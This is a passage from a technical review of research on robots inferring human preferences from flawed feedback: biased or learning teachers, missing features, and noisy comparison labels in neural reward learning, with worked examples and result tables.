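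GeReL inferred both differences from the ratings alone. A version that assumed participants had accurate beliefs inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. The evidence is thin because only 12 people per robot gave valid responses and the test compares the direction of two group averages. It doesn't show that the method can infer any one person's beliefs.

### Temptation and false beliefs

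GeReL models one cause of misleading feedback. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines false beliefs about the world with a bias towards immediate rewards. It models the bias as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and d in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

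People with this bias differ in whether they expect it. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation at the shop. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that leaves out temptation has to treat both routes as noise or as evidence of some odd preference.

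The method jointly infers the person's preferences, beliefs, type and strength of discounting, and amount of random error. It can therefore infer that the person prefers an option they chose less often. In three trips, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the cafe once, by Beth's longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, while a model without temptation gave the doughnut shop the higher probability.

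Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgement of 50 people, 54% of whom also chose the cafe. With so few people, 54% is indistinguishable from an even split. The result suggests that people don't simply count choices, but it only weakly supports the model's exact answer. When another group explained the routes in their own words, they mentioned temptation less often than a false belief, such as not knowing that a shop was closed, or an ordinary preference. The model ranked these explanations similarly. A few trips are seldom enough to identify the right cause, but a joint belief can at least represent that doubt.

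### Plans that fail

People also fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze in which each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on the nearest door, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. It can now never reach the gem. Methods that assume people only pursue goals they can achieve would rule out the blue gem as the agent's goal just when the agent's action makes it most likely.

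Tan and colleagues instead model a person who searches for a plan with a limited, random amount of effort, follows the plan as far as it goes and then searches again. The robot keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predict what the person does. It extends a plan only when the person's actions go past the plan's end, so it doesn't have to compute the best behaviour for every goal in advance.

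The researchers compared the method's inferences with those of eight people who watched ten recordings, six of which showed poor or failed plans. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that used a Boltzmann model of the agent. When the agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key, the new method treated this as evidence of a changed plan, while the Boltzmann method treated it as a random reversal and continued to favour the wrong gem.

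In recordings of five people, the goal the method rated most probable three-quarters of the way through each attempt was correct 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building task with five possible goals. The people did not necessarily plan the way the model assumes, so the result suggests that an approximate account of how people fail can be good enough.

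### Teachers who are still learning

In all these models, the bias is permanent, but a beginner's errors become rarer with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) studies what an observer can learn from someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The observer sees the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoyed them.

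The answer depends on how the viewer learns. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero, the observer can predict well by assuming that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the viewer's. But the observer can't learn how good the other options are. Someone who always watches thrillers might dislike everything else or enjoy everything equally, and the observer could never tell which from those choices.

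The observer can learn more if the viewer makes Boltzmann choices based on an estimate of the rewards that gradually becomes accurate. The observer then only has to count the choices and convert their shares into reward gaps, using the same formula used to compare teachers' reliability. The count includes the early, uninformed choices, but their share of the total shrinks. If the viewer learns quickly enough and no option becomes too rare, the observer needs roughly four times as many observations to halve its average error.

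These guarantees are mathematical, without experiments, and they require the observer to know β. They also require the viewer's errors to fade, so they don't cover a person who remains short-sighted after years of practice.

### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from biases?

Each method so far relies on its designers to say what kinds of mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot cannot work this out from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

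1. Behaviour results from a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the person's biases.
2. The robot can observe only the behaviour. In the most favourable case, it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.
3. Every reward function fits this behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. To prove this, it is enough to consider a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.
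4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't remove the absurd ones. A person might want nothing and act as they do regardless, want at each moment to do exactly what they do, or want the opposite and always choose the worst action. Given the behaviour, a short program can produce any of these explanations.
5. The correct explanation is probably more complicated than these, because it has to describe how strong each bias is in each situation.

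A robot looking for the simplest explanation of human behaviour may therefore settle on an absurd one. Without assumptions about the planner, the robot also risks a large loss. Whatever it does, some reward function fits the behaviour and would make the robot's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

More varied demonstrations usually reduce ambiguity. If the fruit-picking robot saw the person choose between two equally distant trees, it could tell a short-sighted person who likes good fruit from someone who likes poor fruit. But this works only if the robot limits the planners and reward functions it considers. Otherwise, it can always suppose that the person likes poor fruit when that fruit is near and good fruit when the trees are equally far away.

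The first three steps are hard to dispute, and the proof of the third takes two lines. The fourth depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation happens to be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this step holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They offer the fifth only as a conjecture, supported by the complexity of known biases and by people's disagreement about what is rational. Even without the conjecture, simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, much as reversing every reward and every trust value did in the work on reversed experts.

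### Ways round the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's wishes and failings, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set will be enough for a robot to infer the rest. The models of temptation and failed plans already contain such assumptions, since they allow only a few kinds of planner.

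Gong and Zhang reply that the argument applies when the planner is unknown. They fix the planner by assuming that raters correctly work out the best behaviour from whatever they believe about the robot. This leaves only the raters' beliefs and the reward function unknown, so the robot can't explain every rating by assuming a different planner. They accept that different combinations of belief and reward can still fit the same ratings.

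It also helps to learn about a narrower question. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions with incomplete information, where the only unknown preference is how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Someone deciding whether to stop a robot, for example, weighs a needless stop against a missed accident. Everyone decides alike when the evidence is clear, but doubtful cases reveal how a person weighs the two mistakes. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, such cases can identify that weighting exactly, even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

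Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks whose reward function the robot already knows, as in the calibration tasks for β. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes on these tasks as when they pursue their own goals. In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors tried to learn people's biases with a neural network from demonstrations of several similar tasks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues add that the method improved very little on assuming Boltzmann choice, which Shah's team attributed to the network being less reliable than exact planning.

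### How accurate does the teacher model have to be?

No model of a person will be perfect, so Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward the robot infers. They assumed that the correct model would identify the reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann.

In the worst case, a small error in the robot's model of a person can lead it to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a person sets a slider anywhere between 0 and 1, and the robot has to infer whether they prefer low or high settings. The person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that when they prefer low settings, they greatly overrate a tiny range at the top. If the robot sees only one choice and it falls in that range, the robot will wrongly infer that they prefer high settings. Hong and colleagues prove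 that for any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, there is a person like this whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model. They consider such people unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions the robot sees.

They also prove a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The model's error is the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the predicted ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The result requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, and c is the minimum curvature. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. The condition can fail even in a three-by-three grid where moving up is best for low and high values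 of a reward but not in between.

The short-sighted fruit picker doesn't contradict this bound, because that model has a large error. It assigns only a 12% probability to what the person always does. The bound also doesn't guarantee an accurate reward. If c is small, even a modest error in the model allows a large error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who planned only a short way ahead, had false beliefs about how things move, or had not finished learning. In these simulations, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot that assumed the players were skilled could easily mistake the crash site for the target.

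The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and gradually mixed it into the robot's model of skilled play. As the model became more like the players, the robot's estimate of the pad's position improved. The reward had only one unknown number, and the researchers knew where the pad was, so they could measure the improvement. In ordinary use, a robot would have no such check. A model that predicts a person's actions more accurately may still be based on the wrong combination of preferences and biases.

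## What if the intended task is not among the candidates?

Even a good teacher model is of limited use if the hypothesis space does not contain the intended task. Suppose the coffee robot has features for the mug's height and tilt but none for laptops, and its planned path crosses a laptop on the table. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, and slightly down. The robot can only interpret the push as a correction to height or tilt. If it learns from the push, it will carry later mugs too low and still pass over laptops. If it dismisses the push as noise, it ignores a valid correction.

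A robot's belief over the candidates does not show whether the intended task is missing, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. Suppose the push has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the person wants the mug low, and 1 in 10,000 if they want it level. A robot that started with even odds becomes 91% sure that the person wants the mug low, even though neither candidate explains the push well, because its probabilities for the two must add up to 1.

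*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the robot also estimate whether any of its candidates explains a push, and learn less from it when none does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations.

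### Estimating how well any candidate explains a push

The estimate uses β, the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann choice model. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β as a lasting trait of a teacher, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the input at hand and call it the robot's situational confidence. The estimated β is high if the input is close to the best the person could have done under some combination of feature weights, and near 0 if the input looks like a poor choice under every combination. When β is 0, every candidate task gives the input the same probability, so the belief over tasks doesn't change.

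When learning from demonstrations, the robot keeps a joint belief about the weights and β, like the earlier one about the task and the error rate. The researchers give all the weight vectors the same length so that values of β are comparable.

This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For pushes, the robot instead works out how the push changed its known features, and finds the weakest push that would have changed them equally. A person who cared only about those features would have no reason to use more force. The estimate is

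β̂ = k / (2λ × (strength² − weakest strength²))

where k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push and λ sets how much people avoid effort. The less force the person "wastes", the higher β̂ is.

The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, using earlier pushes from people whom the researchers had asked to correct a particular feature. It scales the size of the usual update from a physical correction roughly in proportion to that probability.

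Suppose the robot's only feature is height, a person can push down or sideways (k = 2), and λ is 1. Suppose that in the earlier data, a β̂ near 4 was nine times as common among explained pushes as among unexplained ones, and the reverse was true of a β̂ near 0.1. The table compares a push to lower the mug with a push to avoid the laptop.

| | Push to lower the mug | Push to avoid the laptop |
|---|---|---|
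| Force down / sideways | 3 / 0.5 | 1 / 3 |
| Strength squared | 9.25 | 10 |
| Weakest strength squared, for the same change in height | 9 | 1 |
| β̂ | 4 | 0.11 |
| Probability that height explains the push | 90% | 10% |
| Increase in the weight on "low", ordinary update | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Increase in the weight on "low", scaled update | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The full rule also accounts for how likely the new height is under each explanation. The robot learns almost nothing false from the push away from the laptop, but also nothing about laptops. β̂ also depends on how hard the person pushes. If the effect on height is proportional to the push, pushing twice as hard in the same direction divides β̂ by four, so a firm correction looks less well explained than a gentle one.

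### What people's demonstrations and pushes showed

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features (efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

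| What people tried to do | Feature known to the robot? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear preference among the weights, with the lowest confidence |
| The same, with the person in a different place | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high confidence, from demonstrations that also kept clear of it; low confidence from the others |
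| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration; the right weights from all 12 together |

The last two rows show how the method can go wrong. The robot can be confident about the wrong task when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. It can also have low confidence even when it has the right feature. Most people lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula summed the height at every moment, so the best path by that formula dropped to the table immediately.

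Another 12 people each pushed the robot to correct the cup's height, angle or distance from their body. The researchers then calculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher when the model contained the feature the person was correcting. Pushes meant for a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so the ordinary update learns things nobody intended.

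In the main user study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Each person taught two versions of the robot, one that always trusted their pushes and one that estimated β̂. In two of the four tasks, the robot lacked the feature that needed correcting. The researchers measured regret, the difference in features between the robot's movement and the ideal one. When the feature was missing, the version that estimated β̂ had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less. When the robot had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly.

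Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the new version significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because discounting a push prevents new errors without correcting the original one. The researchers had also learned to interpret β̂ from data with the same few features the study used, so it is unclear how well that calibration would carry over to other tasks.

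### A careless teacher or a missing feature?

A low β̂ could come from a careful person avoiding the laptop or from a careless one who meant to push straight down. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. This matters because the robot should ignore a careless push but find out about the laptop.

The teacher's other pushes can help show whether a push was a mistake. If someone usually pushes accurately when correcting height, a strong sideways push is unlikely to be clumsiness. Repeated pushes in the same direction are also less likely to be accidental. If a careless teacher is equally likely to drift left or right, the chance that ten pushes all drift the same way is 1 in 512.

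The same reasoning applies to the yes-or-no answers from earlier. Suppose the robot considers only places A and B, but the person wants the mug at C and always rejects both. If the robot assumes a 10% error rate, each pair of "no" answers leaves its belief at 50% for each place. The pair has a probability of 0.09 if either A or B is right, 0.25 if the person answers at random, and 0.81 if the person wants neither and answers with 90% reliability. After five such pairs, the answers are about 357 times more probable if the person wants neither than if the person answers at random. The robot can make this comparison only if it includes "neither" as an explicit option.

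But repetition doesn't rule out systematic errors. A person may tip the mug on every push because the arm is awkward to steer, or may reject the right place every time because they misread the instructions. To rule out awkward steering, the robot needs pushes from different situations. If the laptop moves to the other side of the table and the pushes change direction with it, the laptop is a much better explanation than awkward steering. Varied demonstrations helped for the same reason. Some people ignored the laptop and kept the cup away from their body, and including their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence that the laptop was what mattered.

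The environment edits that Ngui and colleagues propose can provide such variation deliberately. In their virtual version of the scene, a person can also replace a full cup with an empty one to test whether the cup's contents matter. However, a flexible enough set of candidates may always contain one that fits a single signal, so Bobu and colleagues expect robots with richer hypothesis spaces to need more, and more varied, data before they can detect that something is missing.

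### Asking the person to teach the feature

The robot can also ask the person for "feature traces". *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) introduced FERL, a method in which the robot stops and asks for these traces when β̂ falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person places the gripper above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

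A neural network learns a feature whose value falls along each trace, from about 1 at the start to about 0 at the end. It uses the Boltzmann formula to compare positions, so a trace doesn't have to be perfectly ordered. The training examples are every pair of positions on a trace, every pair of starting points, and every pair of end points. Ten traces of 21 positions each provide 2,190 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature to its model and goes back to the original push to learn how much the feature matters.

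In tests on a robot arm and in a simulated user study, FERL learned rewards that generalised better than a method based on demonstrations, and needed much less human input. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the work, reports that participants could teach good features and found the procedure intuitive.

FERL assumes that a feature is missing when β̂ is low. Bobu and colleagues argue that a person who has just made a correction presumably knows what they were correcting, but someone who bumped into the arm wasn't correcting anything. It would be safer to ask first whether the person meant the push. The traces can also be ambiguous if a cup stands beside the laptop, so Ngui and colleagues move the objects instead.

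### Naming what the demonstrations left unclear

A robot can also have a feature for laptops but no good evidence about what weight to give it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or didn't pay attention to it. In the paper's model, each feature has its own β, which multiplies the feature's weight. If a feature's β is 0, every possible weight for that feature explains the demonstrations equally well.

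The method, published in May 2026, looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. What counts as a lot differs between features, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't pay attention to each one. The robot uses these simulations to calculate which set of neglected features best explains the observed variation. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from them, it gives the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

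In a simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more. When the teacher had neglected one feature, the method recovered the reward better than asking about randomly chosen features did. When the teacher had neglected two, the method still did better, but the size of its advantage depended on which two.

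Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. It asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers told everyone all four objectives in advance, and the named feature was always the right one. The table shows the average change in reward after the new demonstrations, as a share of the full range of rewards in the test set.

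| Condition | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its behaviour | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature, but β is the same for all features | −0.017 |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that the improvement came mainly from the separate values of β. When the researchers applied those values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature is still useful, because without that the robot has no good reason to assume that the person was paying attention to it. Participants who heard the explanation overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the right feature, whereas those who only watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

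The explanation did not significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. The method assumes that people follow the instruction to concentrate on the named feature and can demonstrate it well. The robot's model must also already include that feature, so the method could not fix the original problem, where the robot had no concept of a laptop.

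### Replacing demonstrations with targeted comparisons

Someone who struggled to show what they wanted may struggle again when asked for another demonstration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October, therefore ask people to compare two trajectories instead. Their robot sorts the features into three groups and adjusts its belief about the weights before asking anything:

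- For features that the demonstrations showed well, it keeps what it learned.
- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For features that are probably irrelevant, it assumes weights near zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features. The robot picks questions by expected information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues did, so it tends to choose trajectories that differ in those features. It can also ask the person to focus on those features when answering.

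The researchers simulated a robot carrying a utensil near a stove and another carrying coffee near a laptop. On average, the adjusted belief gave a 13.0% higher reward after five questions than the standard method, which starts from the unadjusted demonstrations, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. When the robot wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and performed worse until the answers to its questions replaced that information.

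Asking people to concentrate on one feature also had a disadvantage in simulation. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers contained information about that feature but not about how to balance it against the others.

In a study with 12 people, the researchers varied the starting belief and the explanation separately. Each person answered ten questions about each of two tasks in all four conditions. The adjusted belief and the explanation each led to significantly better rewards after ten questions, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload, although participants did not significantly prefer them. All four conditions used the true classification of the features, so the study doesn't show what happens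 when people answer questions based on a wrong diagnosis.

Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of the 12 people who had given demonstrations in the May study. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant.

When the robot explains which feature its question is about, it assumes that the person ignores every other feature. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. If the question is about the laptop and such a person rejects a trajectory because the cup tilts, the robot will attribute the answer to the laptop. Like the May method, this one can only ask about features the robot already has.

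### Editing the robot's features through language

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), also from October, addresses the missing feature directly. Its method, FLEX, lets a person change the robot's features by speaking or typing a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then makes up to three kinds of edit:

1. **Add.** If the existing features don't cover the correction, the language model names a new one and writes the code to calculate it, for example distance from the laptop.
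2. **Generalise.** It looks for the purpose behind the correction and may widen the feature from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. **Mask.** It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in a simulated grid. ALGAE only adds features, while MFE starts with a long list of features and only removes them. USF uses the language model to generate a complete new set in one step. Results for four of the seven scenarios appear below, where 1 is the best possible reward and 0 is the worst.

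| Edit needed | ALGAE | MFE | USF | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

ALGAE and MFE did worst where they lacked the necessary edit, as expected. The comparison with USF is more informative because USF used the same language model and could make any edit. But that model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer one might benefit less from separate steps.

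In simulated tasks, a robot arm received five corrections, and the objects changed between them. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated unnecessary features. The researchers designed the sequences so that all three edits would be needed at some point, which favours FLEX.

Twelve people then typed corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and MFE. They watched the arm in simulation, because some of the alternatives produced erratic movements, and saw the intended trajectory next to the robot's. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intent, and significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance and for avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm. FLEX learned the intended reward by the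 end of the sequence, though nobody corrected the real robot while it was operating.

FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so it can fail when someone has an unusual preference. It also assumes that a correction indicates which features matter but not how much. If someone said "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX would learn nothing about the extra distance.

FLEX also doesn't model the chance that what people say is mistaken. It keeps one set of features instead of a belief over several, so a careless remark can add a feature nobody wanted or remove one that matters. A later correction can undo the edit, but only if someone notices the problem and mentions it. The researchers did, however, test FLEX with people's own imprecise wording.

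## How is mistaken feedback handled when the task is learned by a neural network?

Most of the robots in the previous section could use only features that a person or a language model had named. A neural network can instead learn a reward directly from raw measurements such as joint angles. But the robot can then no longer keep a probability for every candidate task, because there are too many. Even if each of a network's million parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^1,000,000 candidates. Researchers therefore replace these probabilities with substitutes that need less computation, and they discount bad labels while training the network.

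### What replaces the belief

The simplest substitute is a single fitted network. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a network to assign rewards that would predict the answers under the Boltzmann formula. Training reduces the loss, which for one comparison is

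L = −log(probability the network gives to the teacher's choice)

With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

A single network's prediction doesn't show how much the network has left to learn. If it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first clip, the clips may be equally good, or the network may have had too little relevant training data. To tell these cases apart, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, usually of three networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. If all three predict 50%, the clips are probably about equally good. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the comparisons collected so far are not enough to determine the preference. The researchers then asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

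An ensemble of three networks works like a belief with three candidates. It also limits the effect of a single mistake, because each network is trained on a sample drawn with replacement. Each network has about a 37% chance of never seeing a given comparison, so there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the three misses it. A systematic error, however, appears in every sample, and the networks then agree on the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues call their use of disagreement to choose questions "a crude approximation", and in some tasks it chose worse questions than random selection did.

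A third substitute is an approximate probability distribution over a short list of numbers instead of all the parameters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, tested one such method, VPL, in which one network serves many people and a few inferred numbers describe each person's preferences. It did poorly with 50 or 100 labels per person, and they attribute this to having too few labels to determine those numbers. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also describe a task with a short list of 50 or 100 numbers. They train networks on unlabelled movements, then use comparisons to find the numbers for the task. But they keep only the best-fitting list, so the robot still has no measure of its uncertainty.

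### Simulated teachers with adjustable flaws

Researchers often use the simulated teachers from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) to compare methods quickly. Each teacher knows the true reward, and all but one have a single flaw or habit.

| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward | β → ∞ |
| Stochastic | Follows the Boltzmann choice model | β = 1 |
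| Mistake | Finds the better clip, then sometimes gives the opposite answer | ε = 0.1 |
| Myopic | Pays more attention to the end of the clip | Each step back counts for 0.9 times as much |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward | A minimum reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close | A minimum gap |

For the myopic teacher, a reward ten steps before the end counts for only 35% of its value.

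Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Both learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often poorly from the stochastic and mistake teachers, whose labels can be wrong. The better method, PEBBLE, has the robot try varied movements before the first question, so that the early clips are worth comparing. Several of the studies below build on it.

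### Changing the loss

One way to discount bad labels is to build an error rate into the likelihood. Christiano and colleagues did this with the assumption, described earlier, that people answer at random 10% of the time. If p is the probability that an error-free teacher would have given the observed label, according to the network, the loss becomes

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

Their assumption corresponds to an ε of 0.05.

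Another way is to correct the ordinary loss so that the effect of the errors cancels out on average. If L′ is the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, this is (0.8L − 0.2L′)/0.6. Let T be the ordinary loss for the true label of a comparison and W the loss for the wrong label. The teacher gives the true label 80% of the time, and the corrected loss is then (0.8T − 0.2W)/0.6. The other 20% of the time it is (0.8W − 0.2T)/0.6. The average is

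0.8 × (0.8T − 0.2W)/0.6 + 0.2 × (0.8W − 0.2T)/0.6 = (0.64T − 0.04T)/0.6 = T

The terms with W cancel, leaving the loss that perfect labels would have produced, which is why the correction is called unbiased. For example, if the network gives the true label a probability of 90%, T is 0.105 and W is 2.303. The corrected loss is −0.63 when the teacher answers correctly and 3.03 when the teacher errs, and the weighted average is 0.105, the same as T.

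At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proves that, for any number of possible labels, the correction works if the matrix of error probabilities has an inverse. With two labels and one error rate, the matrix has an inverse unless ε = 0.5. Just below 0.5 the correction exists, but the network needs a great many labels because the average comes from large numbers that nearly cancel. At ε = 0.45, for example, the correction multiplies L by 5.5 and L′ by −4.5.

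Surprising labels have very different effects under the two losses. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) derive how strongly a single label pushes the network's predicted reward gap in the label's direction. The values in the table come from their formulas with ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Push from one label | p = 1% | p = 50% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
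| Error rate in the likelihood | (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε) | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Corrected | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

With the ordinary loss, a label to which the network assigns almost zero probability has the largest effect, so one mistaken label can undo a lot of learning. Including an error rate in the likelihood almost eliminates this effect, because a mistake is then the more likely explanation for the label. The drawback is that correct labels also have little effect when they contradict a network that is confidently wrong.

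The corrected loss gives a label that contradicts the network's prediction even more influence than usual and relies on other labels to balance it. It also keeps training the network to be more confident when it is already 99% sure. This is harmless if similar clips have contradictory labels that counteract it, but a flexible network can memorise each comparison separately and reduce its loss below zero without learning the task. *SIGUA* (2018) warns of this kind of overfitting. Preventing the loss from becoming negative helps, though it may not give the best performance.

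### Filtering and relabelling

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removes suspect labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that strongly contradicts the network's prediction is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the network gives every trusted label a probability of at least 90%. The reverse of such a label would get at most 10%, so the filter would treat labels below 10% as suspect. The actual threshold is more tolerant, especially early in training, because the network can also give a correct label a low probability when the behaviour is new.

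The filter leaves suspect labels out of the current update, but they can return later if the network's predictions change. If the network gives a label a probability below 0.1%, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.

The network used to filter the labels is trained on those same labels, so the filter may reject correct labels that would have fixed an early error. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk with a warm start. Before the first question, they train the reward network to predict how unfamiliar each situation is, so that it starts from something better than random values. In tests on the simulated Walker robot with 10% wrong labels, the filter without the warm start scored 688, below PEBBLE's 749, while the full method scored 909.

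The next table shows results with 30% wrong labels from the mistake teacher. Scores are total rewards for the two walking robots and success rates for the two arm tasks.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button pressing | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with softened labels (95% to 5%) | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE without the highest-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
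| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The two methods that removed labels did much better than the one that softened all of them. RIME's lead over the simpler filter was clear for the Walker but negligible for the Quadruped. The simpler filter was helped by its 30% limit on discarded labels, which matched the true error rate. Cheng and colleagues did not test the corrected loss alongside these methods. RIME needed a lot of feedback at this error rate, from 1,000 comparisons for the Walker to 80,000 for hammering. With half as many comparisons, its success rate at button pressing fell from 80% to 39%.

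Huang and colleagues developed a successor called TREND in 2025. It trains three reward networks that choose apparently correct labels for one another to learn from, so each network is less likely to reinforce its own errors. TREND tolerated up to 40% wrong labels but also needed demonstrations.

### Errors that follow a pattern

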